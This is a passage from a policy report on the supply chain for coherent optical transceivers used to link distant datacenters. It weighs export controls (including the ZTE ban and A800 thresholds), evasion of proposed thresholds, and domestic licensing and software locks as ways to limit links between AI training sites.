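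The shortage strengthens a control today but may weaken a future one, because cloud companies that approve more suppliers now will have more to turn to later. *Dell'Oro*, an IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog post on the market in the third quarter of 2026, cites LightCounting research on the wider market for high-speed optical components. LightCounting found that shortages were pushing cloud builders to expand from two or three suppliers to as many as seven.

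### Line systems that buyers purchase separately

Large cloud companies increasingly buy the line system from one vendor and the transceivers from another, which lets them install faster transceivers every few years without replacing the amplifiers and filters along the route. Ciena and Nokia had over 85 percent of this market in the third quarter of 2026, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. In August, Dell'Oro Group named the same two leaders without giving their shares, and put the market's growth at 80 percent in a year.

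If the 85 percent figure is right, the sum of squared market shares is at least 2 × 42.5², or about 3,600. That is twice the merger guidelines' threshold and the highest score for any layer with a published share. The broader, similarly named category "disaggregated WDM", which adds pluggables and other separately sold transceivers to the line systems, is less concentrated. Dell'Oro Group reports in *IPoDWDM Market Forecast to Grow at 27 Percent CAGR* (2026) that Ciena has about 40 percent of that category and Nokia has the next-largest share.

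Buyers have alternatives to the two companies that hold such a large share of the market, so the chokepoint is weaker than that share suggests. Huawei, ZTE and others sell line systems as part of complete systems, so their amplifiers aren't counted in this category. New suppliers can also enter. Cisco has a small share of the line-system market, yet it won an order from one large cloud company for "multi-rail" equipment, which amplifies many fibers in less space and with less power. MarketBeat's *Cisco Systems Sees AI Fueling Optics Growth as Hyperscaler Demand Ramps Up* gives this account from Bill Gartner, who runs Cisco's optical business.

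Gartner also said that pump lasers, which supply the energy in an amplifier, were in short supply. Every vendor's amplifiers need them, so a control on pump lasers would affect more buyers than a control on Ciena and Nokia. But he expected suppliers to catch up within months, which suggests they can add capacity fairly quickly.

The larger problem is that a short, direct link can work without most of this equipment. Controlling the most concentrated layer would therefore give a regulator little influence over links at the short distances where synchronous training works best.

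### Pluggables and the chips inside them

According to Dell'Oro Group, Marvell and Cisco's Acacia led the market for ZR and ZR+ pluggables in the year to March 2026, and Acacia shipped the most modules in the first quarter of 2026, with Marvell second. Both companies are American and design their own DSPs.

Buyers already have many of these modules. By spring 2026, Acacia alone had shipped more than 750,000 coherent ports of 400 Gb/s and more than 40,000 of 800 Gb/s, according to Lightwave's *DCI pushes optical demand to grow 16% in 2026* (2026). The 16 Tb/s link for a trillion-parameter model takes 80 of the 400 Gb/s ports, so 750,000 would be enough for about 9,400 such links. Most of them carry other traffic, but a developer who needed 80 would not need a new source of supply.

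Many brands sell the finished modules, which makes the concentration in DSPs easy to miss. Cignal AI found that Acacia and Marvell dominated DSPs for 400 Gb/s pluggables. Smartoptics and PacketLight, an Israeli company, may use modules based on Acacia's chips. A buyer who switched between such brands could end up with the same DSP, and a control on the DSP's designer would cover both brands.

Cignal AI expects much more competition at 800 Gb/s because Ciena and Nokia are determined to win a share. For years, both companies designed DSPs mainly for their own long-distance equipment, which let them sell the whole system at a premium. But each new high-performance generation cost more to develop and lost more sales to pluggables, so both companies now have a strong reason to put their DSPs into pluggables too.

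The early 800 Gb/s market shows that these chips are only partly interchangeable. Marvell's first DSP for this speed doesn't support the OpenROADM standard for coding data before transmission, so Cignal AI expects it to miss Meta's early orders. Marvell is revising the chip, but Cignal AI isn't sure the new version will let Marvell catch up. A buyer with particular technical needs may have fewer choices than there are suppliers.

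Embedded transceivers are harder to replace than pluggables. Cignal AI expects development of DSPs for the most demanding long-distance networks to stay with equipment makers such as Ciena, Nokia and Huawei. A buyer switching from Ciena to Nokia can't install Ciena's embedded DSP in a Nokia system, so it would have to buy Nokia's transceivers for both ends of the link, although it might keep the existing line system.

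The main designers of coherent DSPs, including companies that design them for their own use, are Ciena, Cisco, Marvell, Nokia and Huawei. A subsidiary of the Japanese telecom group NTT also designs them. Published summaries don't give enough market shares to calculate a concentration score for this layer, but the group is small, and all the leading designers of DSPs for pluggables are outside China.

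### Fewer companies, but easier switching

Mergers are reducing the number of independent suppliers. Nokia completed its purchase of the American company Infinera on 28 February 2025. Infinera had designed its own DSPs and built complete systems around them, so the deal removed an independent company from both layers. According to TelecomTV, Nokia also gained share in the telecom equipment market, partly because of the purchase.

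A pending merger would combine companies at different layers of the supply chain. In November 2026, Marvell (2026) announced an agreement to buy Lumentum, an American maker of lasers and transceivers, for $115 billion including debt. The deal still needs stockholder approval, and CBS News' *Marvell Technology to buy Lumentum in $115 billion AI connectivity deal* gives the first half of 2028 as the expected closing date.

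This deal would not remove a DSP designer, as Nokia's did, but it would make any rival that buys Lumentum's lasers dependent on a competitor. A regulator might find it convenient to deal with one company for both parts, but rivals would have a reason to look for other laser suppliers, perhaps in countries outside the regulator's reach.

Interoperable pluggable modules make it easier for buyers to switch suppliers. Two coherent transceivers can communicate only if they use the same symbol format, symbol rate and error-correction code. Vendors used to choose these privately, so operators usually bought both ends of a link from one company. The Optical Internetworking Forum, an industry group, fixed all three in its 400ZR specification. Other standards cover the socket and the commands a router sends to the module.

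An operator can therefore put one company's pluggables into another company's router and send the light over a third company's line system. According to MarketBeat, Gartner said that 70 percent of the coherent deployments Cisco had managed ran over other vendors' line systems. In such a network, the transceiver maker may not know where the link's two ends are, and the line system maker may not know what equipment is sending the light.

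A control can still work when buyers can easily switch suppliers, as long as every available supplier has to follow the same rule. A buyer who moves from Acacia to Marvell is still dealing with an American company, and Nokia does much of its optical work in the United States. Ciena and Nokia now make pluggables too, so a government has more firms to supervise, but a forbidden buyer still can't get around the control by buying from them. It could by buying compatible pluggables from a Chinese supplier, because the standards that let an operator replace Marvell's products with Cisco's would also let it replace either company's with the Chinese ones.

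### Foundries, lasers and wavelength switches

Further down the chain, there is more evidence of who the suppliers are than of their market shares. Foundries are probably the layer with the fewest suppliers. According to Cignal AI, DSPs need more logic gates and the latest manufacturing processes as symbol rates rise. Marvell uses a 2-nanometer process for its 1.6 Tb/s coherent DSP. Only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States have processes of that class in production, and Marvell said in 2024 that it would develop its 2-nanometer chips with TSMC.

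A DSP designer can't easily switch foundries. Each foundry has its own design rules, so moving a chip means redoing much of the physical design and testing it again, which can take a year or more. Switching is easier for older chips. DSPs for 400 Gb/s pluggables generally used 7-nanometer processes, and those for 100 Gb/s used older processes that more factories can run. A foundry control would therefore be most effective against the newest transceivers, but a link for a trillion-parameter model can use 400 Gb/s or 100 Gb/s ones.

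The laser in a coherent transceiver must hold a very steady wavelength and be tunable so that an operator can assign the module to any channel. Lumentum and Coherent in the United States and Furukawa Electric in Japan sell these lasers. Nokia makes optical chips in its own factories. Cignal AI lists new Nokia plants for indium phosphide, the usual laser material, in San Jose, California, and Chandler, Arizona. Supply of that material raises separate problems for countries that depend on China.

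Modulators can be made from silicon, indium phosphide or lithium niobate, so designers have more choice. Marvell is adding another option. In April 2026, Marvell (2026) announced that it had bought Polariton, which develops very small, fast modulators on silicon, partly for links between datacenters. A control on any one material would mostly push designers toward the others, although a redesign would take time.

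A few specialists make wavelength-selective switches, including the American companies Lumentum, Coherent and Molex. The switches are difficult to make because they must separate closely spaced channels and steer each one without much loss. A telecom network with many branches would have trouble replacing them. But a developer with a direct fiber route can avoid them, so a control on these switches would probably affect telecom operators more than AI sites.

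### Why Innolight's lead doesn't apply here

Reports that Chinese companies dominate optical transceivers are usually about the modules used inside datacenters, which mostly use direct detection and connect racks and switches over short distances. Zhongji Innolight is the world's largest transceiver vendor, as Quinn explains in an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk on the supply chain for these modules. Its position in that market doesn't make it a leader in the coherent modules that link distant sites.

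The names add to the confusion because Coherent, the American company, also sells direct-detection modules. Fast direct-detection modules also contain DSPs, but not coherent ones. Several companies compete in both the coherent and direct-detection markets, and Mint's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum in $115 billion all-stock deal* (2026) lists Coherent and Innolight as Lumentum's rivals without distinguishing between those markets.

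The market inside datacenters is also much larger by volume. Gartner contrasted sales of a few thousand optical modules to a telecom operator with a hypothetical request from a cloud company for a million a month. One month of that order would exceed the total number of 400 Gb/s coherent ports Acacia had shipped by spring 2026. Market share for all optical transceivers therefore shows little about who makes coherent ones.

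Chinese companies assemble and sell many of these modules but rely on Western suppliers for parts in the middle of the supply chain, according to Quinn. A control on those parts could affect Innolight, which would matter for sites close enough to link by direct detection. It would also disrupt ordinary datacenter construction far more than a control on coherent DSPs would.

The two markets may overlap more in the future because of "coherent lite", a simplified coherent design for short links. Cignal AI describes failed deployments at 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s but sees long-term potential for it to displace direct detection inside datacenters at 3.2 Tb/s and above. Ciena, Marvell and Qualcomm design DSPs for it, which adds another American company to the list. If the technology succeeds, a rule that covers every coherent transceiver would also apply to large numbers of modules used only for links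 within a building. Regulators could instead define the controlled product by how much dispersion its DSP can correct, since long links require that correction.

### Choosing a layer to control

The table applies the two tests to each layer. The substitution verdicts are inferences from the market evidence and how the equipment works. They are least certain for the last four rows.

| Layer | Main makers and home countries | Evidence of concentration | Can a developer avoid the main makers? |
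|---|---|---|---|
| Complete systems | Huawei, ZTE (China); Ciena, Cisco (US); Nokia (Finland) | Top four above 80% in the year to March 2026 | Yes, by buying from smaller makers or combining separate parts |
| Separate line systems | Ciena (US); Nokia (Finland) | Reportedly above 85% together in 3Q 2026 | Yes on short routes; harder on long ones |
| ZR and ZR+ pluggables | Cisco's Acacia, Marvell, Ciena (US); Nokia (Finland) | Acacia and Marvell lead | Partly; other brands may contain the same DSPs |
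| Coherent DSPs | Cisco, Marvell, Ciena (US); Nokia (Finland); Huawei (China) | Two firms dominated 400G pluggables; 800G is more open | Not on long routes, except with Chinese or existing equipment |
| Foundries for the newest DSPs | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US) | Very few firms can make 2-nanometer chips | Yes, by using older transceivers |
| Tunable lasers and modulators | Lumentum, Coherent (US); Furukawa (Japan); Nokia (Finland) | Few established makers; no comparable shares | Several sources, and several materials for modulators |
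| Wavelength-selective switches | Lumentum, Coherent, Molex (US) | Few specialists; no comparable shares | Yes, on a direct route |

DSP designers look like the best place to restrict supply because they are few and every coherent link depends on their products. Ciena, Cisco, Nokia and Huawei both make equipment and design DSPs, so moving the control from equipment makers to DSP designers would keep them on the list. The main addition would be Marvell. More importantly, a rule on the chips would also cover brands that buy their DSPs from another company, such as a Norwegian company selling modules with an American chip.

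Foundries are a more extreme case because they could block production but know very little about where the chips end up. They could refuse to manufacture for a particular designer, or a government could require them to accept only designs with a certain function. If a DSP measured 150 square millimeters, a size assumed for illustration, one standard wafer would yield about 400 before defects, enough for ten links of 40 transceivers each. The 200,000 800 Gb/s ports that Cignal AI forecast for 2026 would take about 500 wafers. The foundry could not tell from a wafer which of those ports will connect AI sites.

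An equipment maker that designs a long-distance system for a customer needs to know the route, the amplifier sites and the planned capacity, so it can recognize a large link between two datacenters before it ships anything. It learns much less when the customer buys pluggables in bulk and installs them itself, as customers increasingly do.

The best layer to control therefore depends on whom a government wants to stop. To keep new coherent equipment out of an entire country, it would do better to work through DSP designers, backed by the foundries for the newest chips. To block a link between two particular AI sites, it would need what the equipment makers know about the customer. DSP designers could help block such a link only if they required module makers and resellers to identify the final buyer. That requirement would be easiest to enforce at Ciena, Cisco and Nokia, which sell much of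 their own equipment directly, and hardest among the many partners that build modules with Marvell's chips.

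## What could export controls achieve, and what happened when they hit ZTE?

Cisco, Marvell and Ciena, three of the main designers of coherent DSPs, are American, so US export law is the most direct way to keep new coherent equipment from a foreign buyer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers most of that law and can restrict an export because of what the product is, who is buying it, or how a foreign company made it.

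Each entry on the Commerce Control List describes goods, software or know-how by their technical parameters and gives one or more reasons for control. Those reasons determine which countries an exporter needs a license to export to.

The bureau can restrict a buyer by adding it to the Entity List. Exporters then usually need a license to send that buyer anything under US jurisdiction, including products they could ship freely to its competitors. A harsher measure, the denial order, bars a company that broke the rules from receiving any product under US jurisdiction. The Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), a bulletin on trade controls, reports 29 additions to the Entity List on one day in October 2025, 19 of them in China. Listed companies can respond by buying through affiliates. In September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but in November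 it suspended that change for a year.

Foreign direct product rules let the United States claim jurisdiction over goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. Most advanced chips could qualify, because their designers use American software and foundries use American machines. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, counts more than a dozen of these rules. Each applies only to particular countries, companies or products, so the bureau would probably have to write a new one for coherent optics. The new rule could cover a transceiver that Nokia builds in Europe.

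Even after delivery, US rules forbid people to use, finance or service an item they know was exported illegally. "Knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. According to Morgan Lewis, an exporter paid $140 million in July 2025 in the first corporate settlement based on that part of the definition. An operator with smuggled transceivers might therefore lose repairs and software updates as well as future deliveries.

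### What the list already covers

Coherent equipment is already on the Commerce Control List but is barely restricted. Entry 5A991 in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, covers telecom equipment that uses a laser together with coherent transmission or detection, wavelength multiplexing or optical amplification. That includes transceivers, terminals and amplifiers of any speed. A separate line for digital equipment starts at 45 megabits per second, about one 18,000th of an 800 Gb/s channel. Ordinary single-mode fiber more than 50 meters long is also on the list.

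The US controls coherent transceivers only for anti-terrorism reasons, and that control by itself requires a license for a few heavily sanctioned countries but not for China. US suppliers can therefore sell the transceivers to most Chinese buyers without a license, unless a rule on the buyer or the use applies. TrendForce's market research report *Optical Interconnect Supply Chain Restructuring and Opportunities* likewise finds no standalone embargo on optical modules, only "collateral controls" that depend on their end use and the systems they connect to.

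Know-how and fast converters face stricter rules:

| Entry | What it covers | License for China? |
|---|---|---|
| 5A991.b.5 | Coherent, wavelength-multiplexing and optical amplification equipment | Generally no |
| 5E001.c.2.d | Know-how for developing or producing equipment with channels less than 100 gigahertz apart | Yes |
| 5E001.c.3 | Know-how for equipment with optical switches that take less than 1 millisecond | Yes |
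| 3A001.a.5 | Converter chips, such as 8-bit analog-to-digital converters above 1.3 billion samples per second | Yes |
| 3A001.a.14 | Chips that combine such a converter with storage or processing | Yes, unless the chip takes the status of the equipment it is for |

The 100-gigahertz threshold is based on an older idea that better equipment packs narrow channels closer together. It therefore covers slower channels with narrower spacing but not an 800 Gb/s channel, which is too wide. The control on optical switches also misses most of its apparent target, because wavelength-selective switches typically take tens of milliseconds or more to switch, too slow for it to apply.

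Converters are a closer match. The receiver in Nokia's 800 Gb/s design must sample the signal more than 135 billion times a second, over 100 times the threshold for 8-bit converters. A coherent DSP digitizes a signal and processes it on the same chip, which is what 3A001.a.14 describes. But under a general note to this part of the list, a chip designed unalterably for one function in other equipment has the same status as that equipment. A DSP made only for transceivers may therefore fall under 5A991. A designer could probably also use 7-bit converters, which have no speed limit on the list.

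Older versions of the list also covered know-how for coherent transmission and for equipment above a certain total data rate. Governments raised that rate from 120 to 560 Gb/s, probably through the changes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015). The entries for both kinds of know-how are now blank. A single modern channel would exceed even the higher limit.

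### Which other governments would have to join?

Many of these entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common lists of civilian goods with military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) reports that the group has 41 members and changes its lists by consensus. Russia is a member, so it could veto a control on coherent equipment. The group still functions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that it updated its lists that December. But China, Israel and Taiwan, where TSMC is based, are not members, so even a unanimous decision would not bind them.

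Wassenaar controls also tend to loosen as products spread. The 2016 US rule raised the permitted speed of some 14-bit converters from 125 million to 250 million samples per second. It also dropped a control on a type of plasma etching machine used in chipmaking, because buyers could get the machines elsewhere. Anyone proposing a control on coherent transceivers would have to explain why the availability of Huawei's products would not make it pointless.

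A smaller group of countries could act without Wassenaar. To control coherent DSPs, it would need at least the United States, Japan (for NTT's subsidiary), and either Finland or the European Union (for Nokia). Taiwan would have to enforce any rule at TSMC, and South Korea at Samsung. Norway and Israel matter less, since their firms' modules probably contain American DSPs. Canada matters because Ciena and Nokia both design optical equipment there.

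The European Union recently showed that it can do this. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a November 2025 update that for the first time included items on which the international regimes had not agreed. Without allied consent, the United States could still try to bind these companies with a foreign direct product rule. That would be faster, but the bureau would rely on foreign companies to comply and on their governments not to obstruct it.

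### Why the United States cut off ZTE

The only real test of a ban on optical components was the ZTE case, which had nothing to do with AI. ZTE had supplied American equipment to networks in Iran and shipped telecom equipment to North Korea. It later admitted 380 violations, 96 of which involved evading or obstructing the investigation. Employees on a "Contract Data Induction Team" destroyed and altered records, and each faced a penalty of one million yuan if they revealed the team's work.

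In March 2016 the Commerce Department put ZTE on the Entity List. About three weeks later it granted temporary relief, which it kept extending while the two sides negotiated. Cignal AI reports that Chinese equipment makers stockpiled excess components that year, and that some people at ZTE thought Huawei was buying parts to keep them from ZTE. The short ban therefore did little lasting damage to ZTE, but it gave the company a reason and the time to prepare for another ban.

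A settlement in March 2017 imposed $1.19 billion in civil and criminal penalties, of which ZTE paid $892 million. The bureau suspended the remaining $300 million, along with a seven-year denial of export privileges, on condition that ZTE told the truth and broke no more rules. ZTE claimed it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees and officials. The bureau asked for evidence in February 2018 and learned that ZTE had not sent the promised reprimands and had paid 2016 bonuses to all but one of those employees.

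The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* put the seven-year denial into effect in April 2018. ZTE had argued that it would never have risked such an order over a few letters and bonuses, because a denial "would effectively destroy the Company". The bureau answered that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation and that another fine was unlikely to change the company.

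### What ZTE could not replace

ZTE's optical equipment needed wavelength-selective switches and tunable lasers with a very pure wavelength. Cignal AI found no suppliers of either outside the United States. ZTE also depended on Acacia, then an independent American company, for coherent DSPs and transceivers. ZTE was one of the largest makers of optical transport equipment, with a third of the Chinese market, but under the export controls it could not build new systems or add capacity to those already in the field.

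In theory, ZTE could have bought DSPs from other suppliers. In Lightwave's *What's next for ZTE, and optical suppliers, after ban* (2018), Vladimir Kozlov of the research firm LightCounting named NEL, an NTT subsidiary in Japan, and HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, as alternatives. But HiSilicon had little reason to help ZTE, which competed with Huawei. Kozlov also pointed out that many Chinese and Japanese modules contained American parts that the ban might cover.

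Japanese suppliers did not fill the gap. All of Cignal AI's contacts in Japan expected their companies to refuse ZTE while awaiting guidance from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. This is probably the most encouraging part of the case for anyone planning a joint control, since companies held back before their own government had made a rule. But the evidence covers only a few weeks of uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether NEL would have given up the business for seven years.

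American suppliers lost sales too. According to Cignal AI, ZTE accounted for 30 percent of Acacia's 2017 business and 18 percent of sales at Oclaro, a laser maker. Acacia's stock fell by about 36 percent in a day. Converge Digest's *Acacia is cautiously optimistic with recent lifting of ZTE ban* (2018) reports that Acacia's second-quarter revenue fell 18 percent from the year before, to $65.0 million, and that the company had a net loss of $3.2 million. Other firms lost much less. Lightwave reported that ZTE accounted for about 1 percent of revenue at NeoPhotonics, another component maker, and that ZTE's supply chain partners accounted for another 3 percent.

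### A collapse that did not come

Cignal AI predicted that ZTE would not survive a year, let alone seven, without American technology. It expected Huawei and FiberHome, another Chinese equipment maker, to take over ZTE's business in China after about 12 months of adjustment. It also cut its forecast for second-quarter optical equipment revenue in China by 25 percent.

Part of the prediction had come true by May, when ZTE told investors that its main operations had stopped. But that month President Trump said he was working with President Xi to get the company back into business, and by June ZTE had a new settlement with the Commerce Department. Worcester Business Journal's *Acacia Communications awaiting OK to resume business with sanctioned Chinese firm ZTE* puts the settlement's cost at $1.4 billion. ZTE also had to replace its board and senior leadership and pay for a compliance team chosen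 by the department. A new denial order, suspended for ten years, would take effect if ZTE broke the rules again. Some senators tried to restore the ban but failed, and the department lifted it in July, just under three months after it began.

ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan in 2018, roughly equal to the $1 billion it paid upfront under the settlement. It survived, and Dell'Oro now ranks it among the four largest makers of optical transport systems.

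Cignal AI wrongly expected the department to hold out much longer, perhaps forever. Its technical analysis assumed a permanent order, so the order's early end did not refute that analysis. Buyers and suppliers know that a government can reverse an order against one company as part of a wider bargain, so they may prefer to wait instead of making expensive changes. If an AI agreement relied on export denials, its members would need to convince developers that the denials would outlast the next trade negotiation.

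The episode supports the narrow claim that a manufacturer without large stocks can stop work within weeks when it loses parts that have no other source. ZTE was unusually exposed in April 2018. Cignal AI believed that ZTE and Huawei had stopped building up inventory because they thought the case was over. A three-month ban would have done much less harm to a company with a year's stock. The ban was also too short to show whether other suppliers would have developed substitutes, and China now makes more of these parts itself.

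An AI developer also needs far less equipment than ZTE did. ZTE required a steady flow of thousands of components, plus chips and software for its phones and other products, while a developer linking two sites might need 40 transceivers once. Cignal AI doubted that a black market could supply ZTE at any useful scale, since no company wanted to anger the Commerce Department, but finding 40 transceivers through a reseller is much easier. The ZTE case is better evidence that the United States could disrupt a foreign equipment maker than that it could stop one link between AI sites.

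### What the A800 showed about thresholds

A permanent rule on products would have to define what it covers, and the history of AI chip controls shows how a definition can fail. In October 2022 the bureau restricted exports of advanced chips to China. A chip needed a license if it met thresholds for both computing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. The connection threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, the speed of NVIDIA's A100.

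NVIDIA responded within about a month with the A800, which had the same computing performance but connections of only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800, a similarly limited version of the faster H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which shows how much capability the rule had allowed.

The rule failed because a product had to cross both thresholds, so NVIDIA could avoid it by lowering the one that mattered less to customers. The bureau removed the connection speed threshold in October 2023. The current entry in the eCFR covers any datacenter chip with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The A800 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, so it is now covered. A second threshold, for performance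 relative to chip area, covers some less powerful chips.

A threshold on optical equipment would be even easier to get around. An owner of slower transceivers can make up the missing speed by installing more of them, while an A800 owner can't add connections because the number on each chip is fixed.

### Testing thresholds for coherent equipment

The earlier example of a 16 Tb/s link between sites 1,000 km apart can be used to compare possible thresholds. The link needs 40 transceivers of 800 Gb/s. The examples below are illustrative, and the estimates of how companies would respond are inferred from how the equipment works.

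Suppose a rule covers transceivers that send 100 billion symbols per second or more. A vendor could avoid the rule by making one that sends 99 billion. At eight bits per symbol, that is 792 Gb/s before error correction, enough to carry 600 Gb/s of data. The link would need 54 transceivers instead of 40. At the $10,000 price assumed earlier, the extra 14 would cost $140,000, far less than one rack of AI chips.

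A limit on data per channel fails in the same way. If the rule starts at 800 Gb/s, buyers can use 80 modules of 400 Gb/s each. They may not need more fiber, because the usual spacing is 75 gigahertz for 400 Gb/s channels and 150 gigahertz for 800 Gb/s channels, so 40 of the slower channels occupy the same 3 terahertz as 20 of the faster ones. A vendor could also put two 400 Gb/s channels in one module, unless the rule counted the module's total.

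Lowering either threshold to cover the 100 Gb/s generation would close most of these gaps. It would also cover nearly all the coherent equipment that telecom operators buy, including products more than a decade old.

Reach looks more promising because coherent equipment is hard to replace over long distances. But the reach on a product sheet depends on the fiber, the amplifiers and the chosen data rate, and a vendor could advertise a shorter one. A regulator could instead use the amount of chromatic dispersion that the DSP can correct. Standard fiber adds about 17 picoseconds per nanometer (ps/nm) of dispersion for every kilometer. A threshold of 5,000 ps/nm would allow links of nearly 300 km and exclude a direct 1,000 km link, which accumulates about 17,000 ps/nm.

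The developer could still divide the route into four 250 km sections. Where two sections meet, one transceiver would recover the data and another would send it on, which removes the accumulated dispersion. The link would need 160 transceivers instead of 40, and the extra 120 would cost $1.2 million at the assumed price, still less than half the price of a rack. The developer could also use special fiber or gratings that cancel dispersion. This threshold would therefore be more expensive to evade than the other thresholds, but it would not cover links of 10 to 100 km, the distances that Papavasileiou and colleagues consider best for training.

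| Threshold | Product or method that avoids it | Transceivers for 16 Tb/s over 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 Gb/s transceivers | 40 |
| 100 billion symbols per second | 600 Gb/s transceivers at 99 billion | 54 |
| 800 Gb/s per channel | 400 Gb/s transceivers | 80 |
| Dispersion of 5,000 ps/nm | Four 250 km sections at 800 Gb/s | 160 |

Nokia's DSP has an adjustable data rate, so a vendor might also sell full-speed hardware with a software setting that keeps it below the limit, and a buyer might find a way to change that setting. The AI chip entry avoids this kind of problem by basing its limit on a chip's highest theoretical performance, and an optical rule would have to do the same.

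### A definition that is harder to escape

The existing entry 5A991 has an advantage over all these numbers because it covers equipment that uses coherent transmission or detection at any speed, so a vendor can't avoid control by slowing a product down. The bureau could keep this definition and add a stronger reason for control for particular destinations. The difficulty would then be licensing, since exporters would need permission for large amounts of ordinary telecom equipment.

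A limit on the total capacity each buyer may receive without a license could reduce that burden. Eighty transceivers of 400 Gb/s would count the same as 40 of 800 Gb/s, so buyers would gain no advantage by choosing slower products. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days to ration computing power among countries, is a partial precedent. According to Morgan Lewis, the rule was still formally in force in February 2026, but the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce it. A capacity limit on optics would still fail against a buyer that split orders among several companies or used transceivers it already owned.

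Another approach is to regulate how the equipment is used. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the October 2022 rule combined new list entries with controls on end uses, including supercomputers. A similar rule could require a license when an exporter knows that a coherent link will join AI sites above a certain size. In its current guidance on AI chips, the bureau already asks exporters to look closely at datacenters able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced hardware, and it treats an unknown installation address as a warning sign. For optics, the exporter would have to ask about both ends of the link, which would be hardest for distributors of pluggables.

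Foundries could help to enforce a rule on DSPs. Under the AI chip entry, they must presume that certain advanced chips need a license unless an exception applies. One exception covers chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors, if an approved company packages them or the foundry does so outside China. Many coherent DSPs would probably qualify for this exception. A new presumption could instead cover chips that combine very fast converters with large amounts of signal processing, which a foundry might recognize from the design. But the rule would also need a test, such as whether the chip corrects dispersion, to exclude the similar chips in fast direct-detection modules.

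The government can use export licenses to gather information as well as to block sales. When the bureau moved to case-by-case review of some chip exports to China, it required buyers to screen their own customers, including those who use the chips remotely. A license for coherent equipment could similarly require the buyer to report where it installs each end of a link. It would be simplest to add that condition to the license for the site's AI chips, if the site needs one, because the government is already examining the same buyer and building.

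### Links that cross no border

Export controls apply when goods, software or know-how leave a country, and US rules can still apply when an exported item is resold abroad. They do not apply when an American supplier delivers American equipment within the United States, so Google could buy every transceiver for its Iowa and Nebraska sites from Ciena without being subject to them. Datacenter interconnect sales are strongest in North America, so the controls do not cover many of the largest links that companies are building now.

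Other countries could in theory restrict what they ship to the United States. Taiwan's TSMC makes many of the chips in American equipment, and Japan supplies some of the lasers. But these governments would have to target their main ally in export controls. Current rules strongly favor shipments to the United States. Global Affairs Canada, for example, exempts them from most of its controls on such goods.

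Chinese export controls likewise would not stop Huawei from connecting two sites in China, because it needs no export license to do so. Limiting links everywhere would therefore require domestic law in each country that both makes the equipment and hosts AI sites.

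## Could governments license the purchase and use of this equipment at home?

A government would need a licensing law to cover links within its borders, and it could model the paperwork on microwave radio licensing. In the United States, a company that sends data by microwave between two towers needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which records the location of both ends. In some bands, the company gets one national license and then registers each link in a database. The FCC does this to keep links from interfering with each other. Fiber doesn't have that problem, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law for optical links.

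The design below is an illustration, not a published proposal.

### From application to scrapping

Suppose a country caps the computing power at each AI site and keeps a register of those sites. A license could then work in five steps:

1. Makers, distributors and resellers of coherent transceivers register with the regulator, as do owners of AI sites.
2. The company that will own the transceivers applies for a license for each link. It declares the address and owner of the site at each end, whose fiber the link uses, how many transceivers it needs and their maximum capacity.
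3. The regulator looks up both addresses. If neither is an AI site, it approves the application automatically. If both are, it adds the new capacity to what the two sites already share. If the total exceeds a set limit, it refuses the license or counts the two sites as one under the compute cap.
4. The vendor ships only after it receives a license number, and only to an address on the license. It reports the serial numbers when it packs the order, because it doesn't assign particular units before then. The buyer confirms the installation within, say, 30 days.
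5. The owner reports every later move, sale, repair or disposal, and remains responsible for each serial number until the regulator closes or transfers the entry.

The 16 Tb/s link in the earlier example would take one application and 40 serial numbers, plus a few spares.

Repairs need a faster procedure, since an operator can't wait for approval while a link is down. The operator could install a spare already on the register and report the swap within a few days. The vendor would record the failed unit's return and whether it repaired or scrapped the unit. In a resale, the seller's entry in the register would stay open until the regulator approved the buyer's license, which gives the seller a reason to report the sale. A recycler would certify that it had destroyed the DSP in each scrapped unit.

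The license would also have to cover leases, because a developer could otherwise rent channels from a telecom operator without owning a transceiver. The operator knows where it hands the signal over to its customer, so it could file the declaration whenever both ends are AI sites. Operators can also redirect channels with wavelength-selective switches, so a license for a branching network would have to list every AI site that a channel could reach.

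A requirement to license each link's operation would be much harder to avoid than a requirement to license transceiver purchases, which covers only new coherent equipment. An operating license can cover every connection that leaves an AI site, including those that use previously purchased modules or direct detection over spare fiber. However, it relies mainly on the site's owner, with vendors only supplying shipping records for inspectors to compare with the owner's declaration. Unless the equipment itself reports its connections, those records may be the best independent check on what the owner claims to have installed.

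### Unlocking capacity with software

Vendors already sell some optical equipment with part of its capacity locked. Infinera, which Nokia now owns, introduced one such scheme, Instant Bandwidth, in 2012. It shipped hardware that could carry 500 Gb/s, and customers paid to activate that capacity in steps of 100 Gb/s. They paid less upfront and could add capacity without sending a technician.

In a secure version, the vendor creates a small file that lists a device's serial number and the capacity its owner may use, then signs the file with a secret cryptographic key. The device checks the signature before it raises its data rate. Changing the file invalidates the signature, and a copy won't work on another device because the serial number doesn't match. Some commercial schemes only warn the customer or record the extra use.

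A regulator could require vendors to ship transceivers locked and to issue the file that unlocks them only after the buyer has declared both ends of the link. It could also require its own signature as well as the vendor's, so that a vendor could not unlock a transceiver alone. A stolen or diverted transceiver would then be useless until someone broke the lock. Files that expire would force owners to renew their declarations, but an expired file could also cut off hospitals and emergency calls. For telecom networks, it would be safer to let the transceiver keep working and fine the owner.

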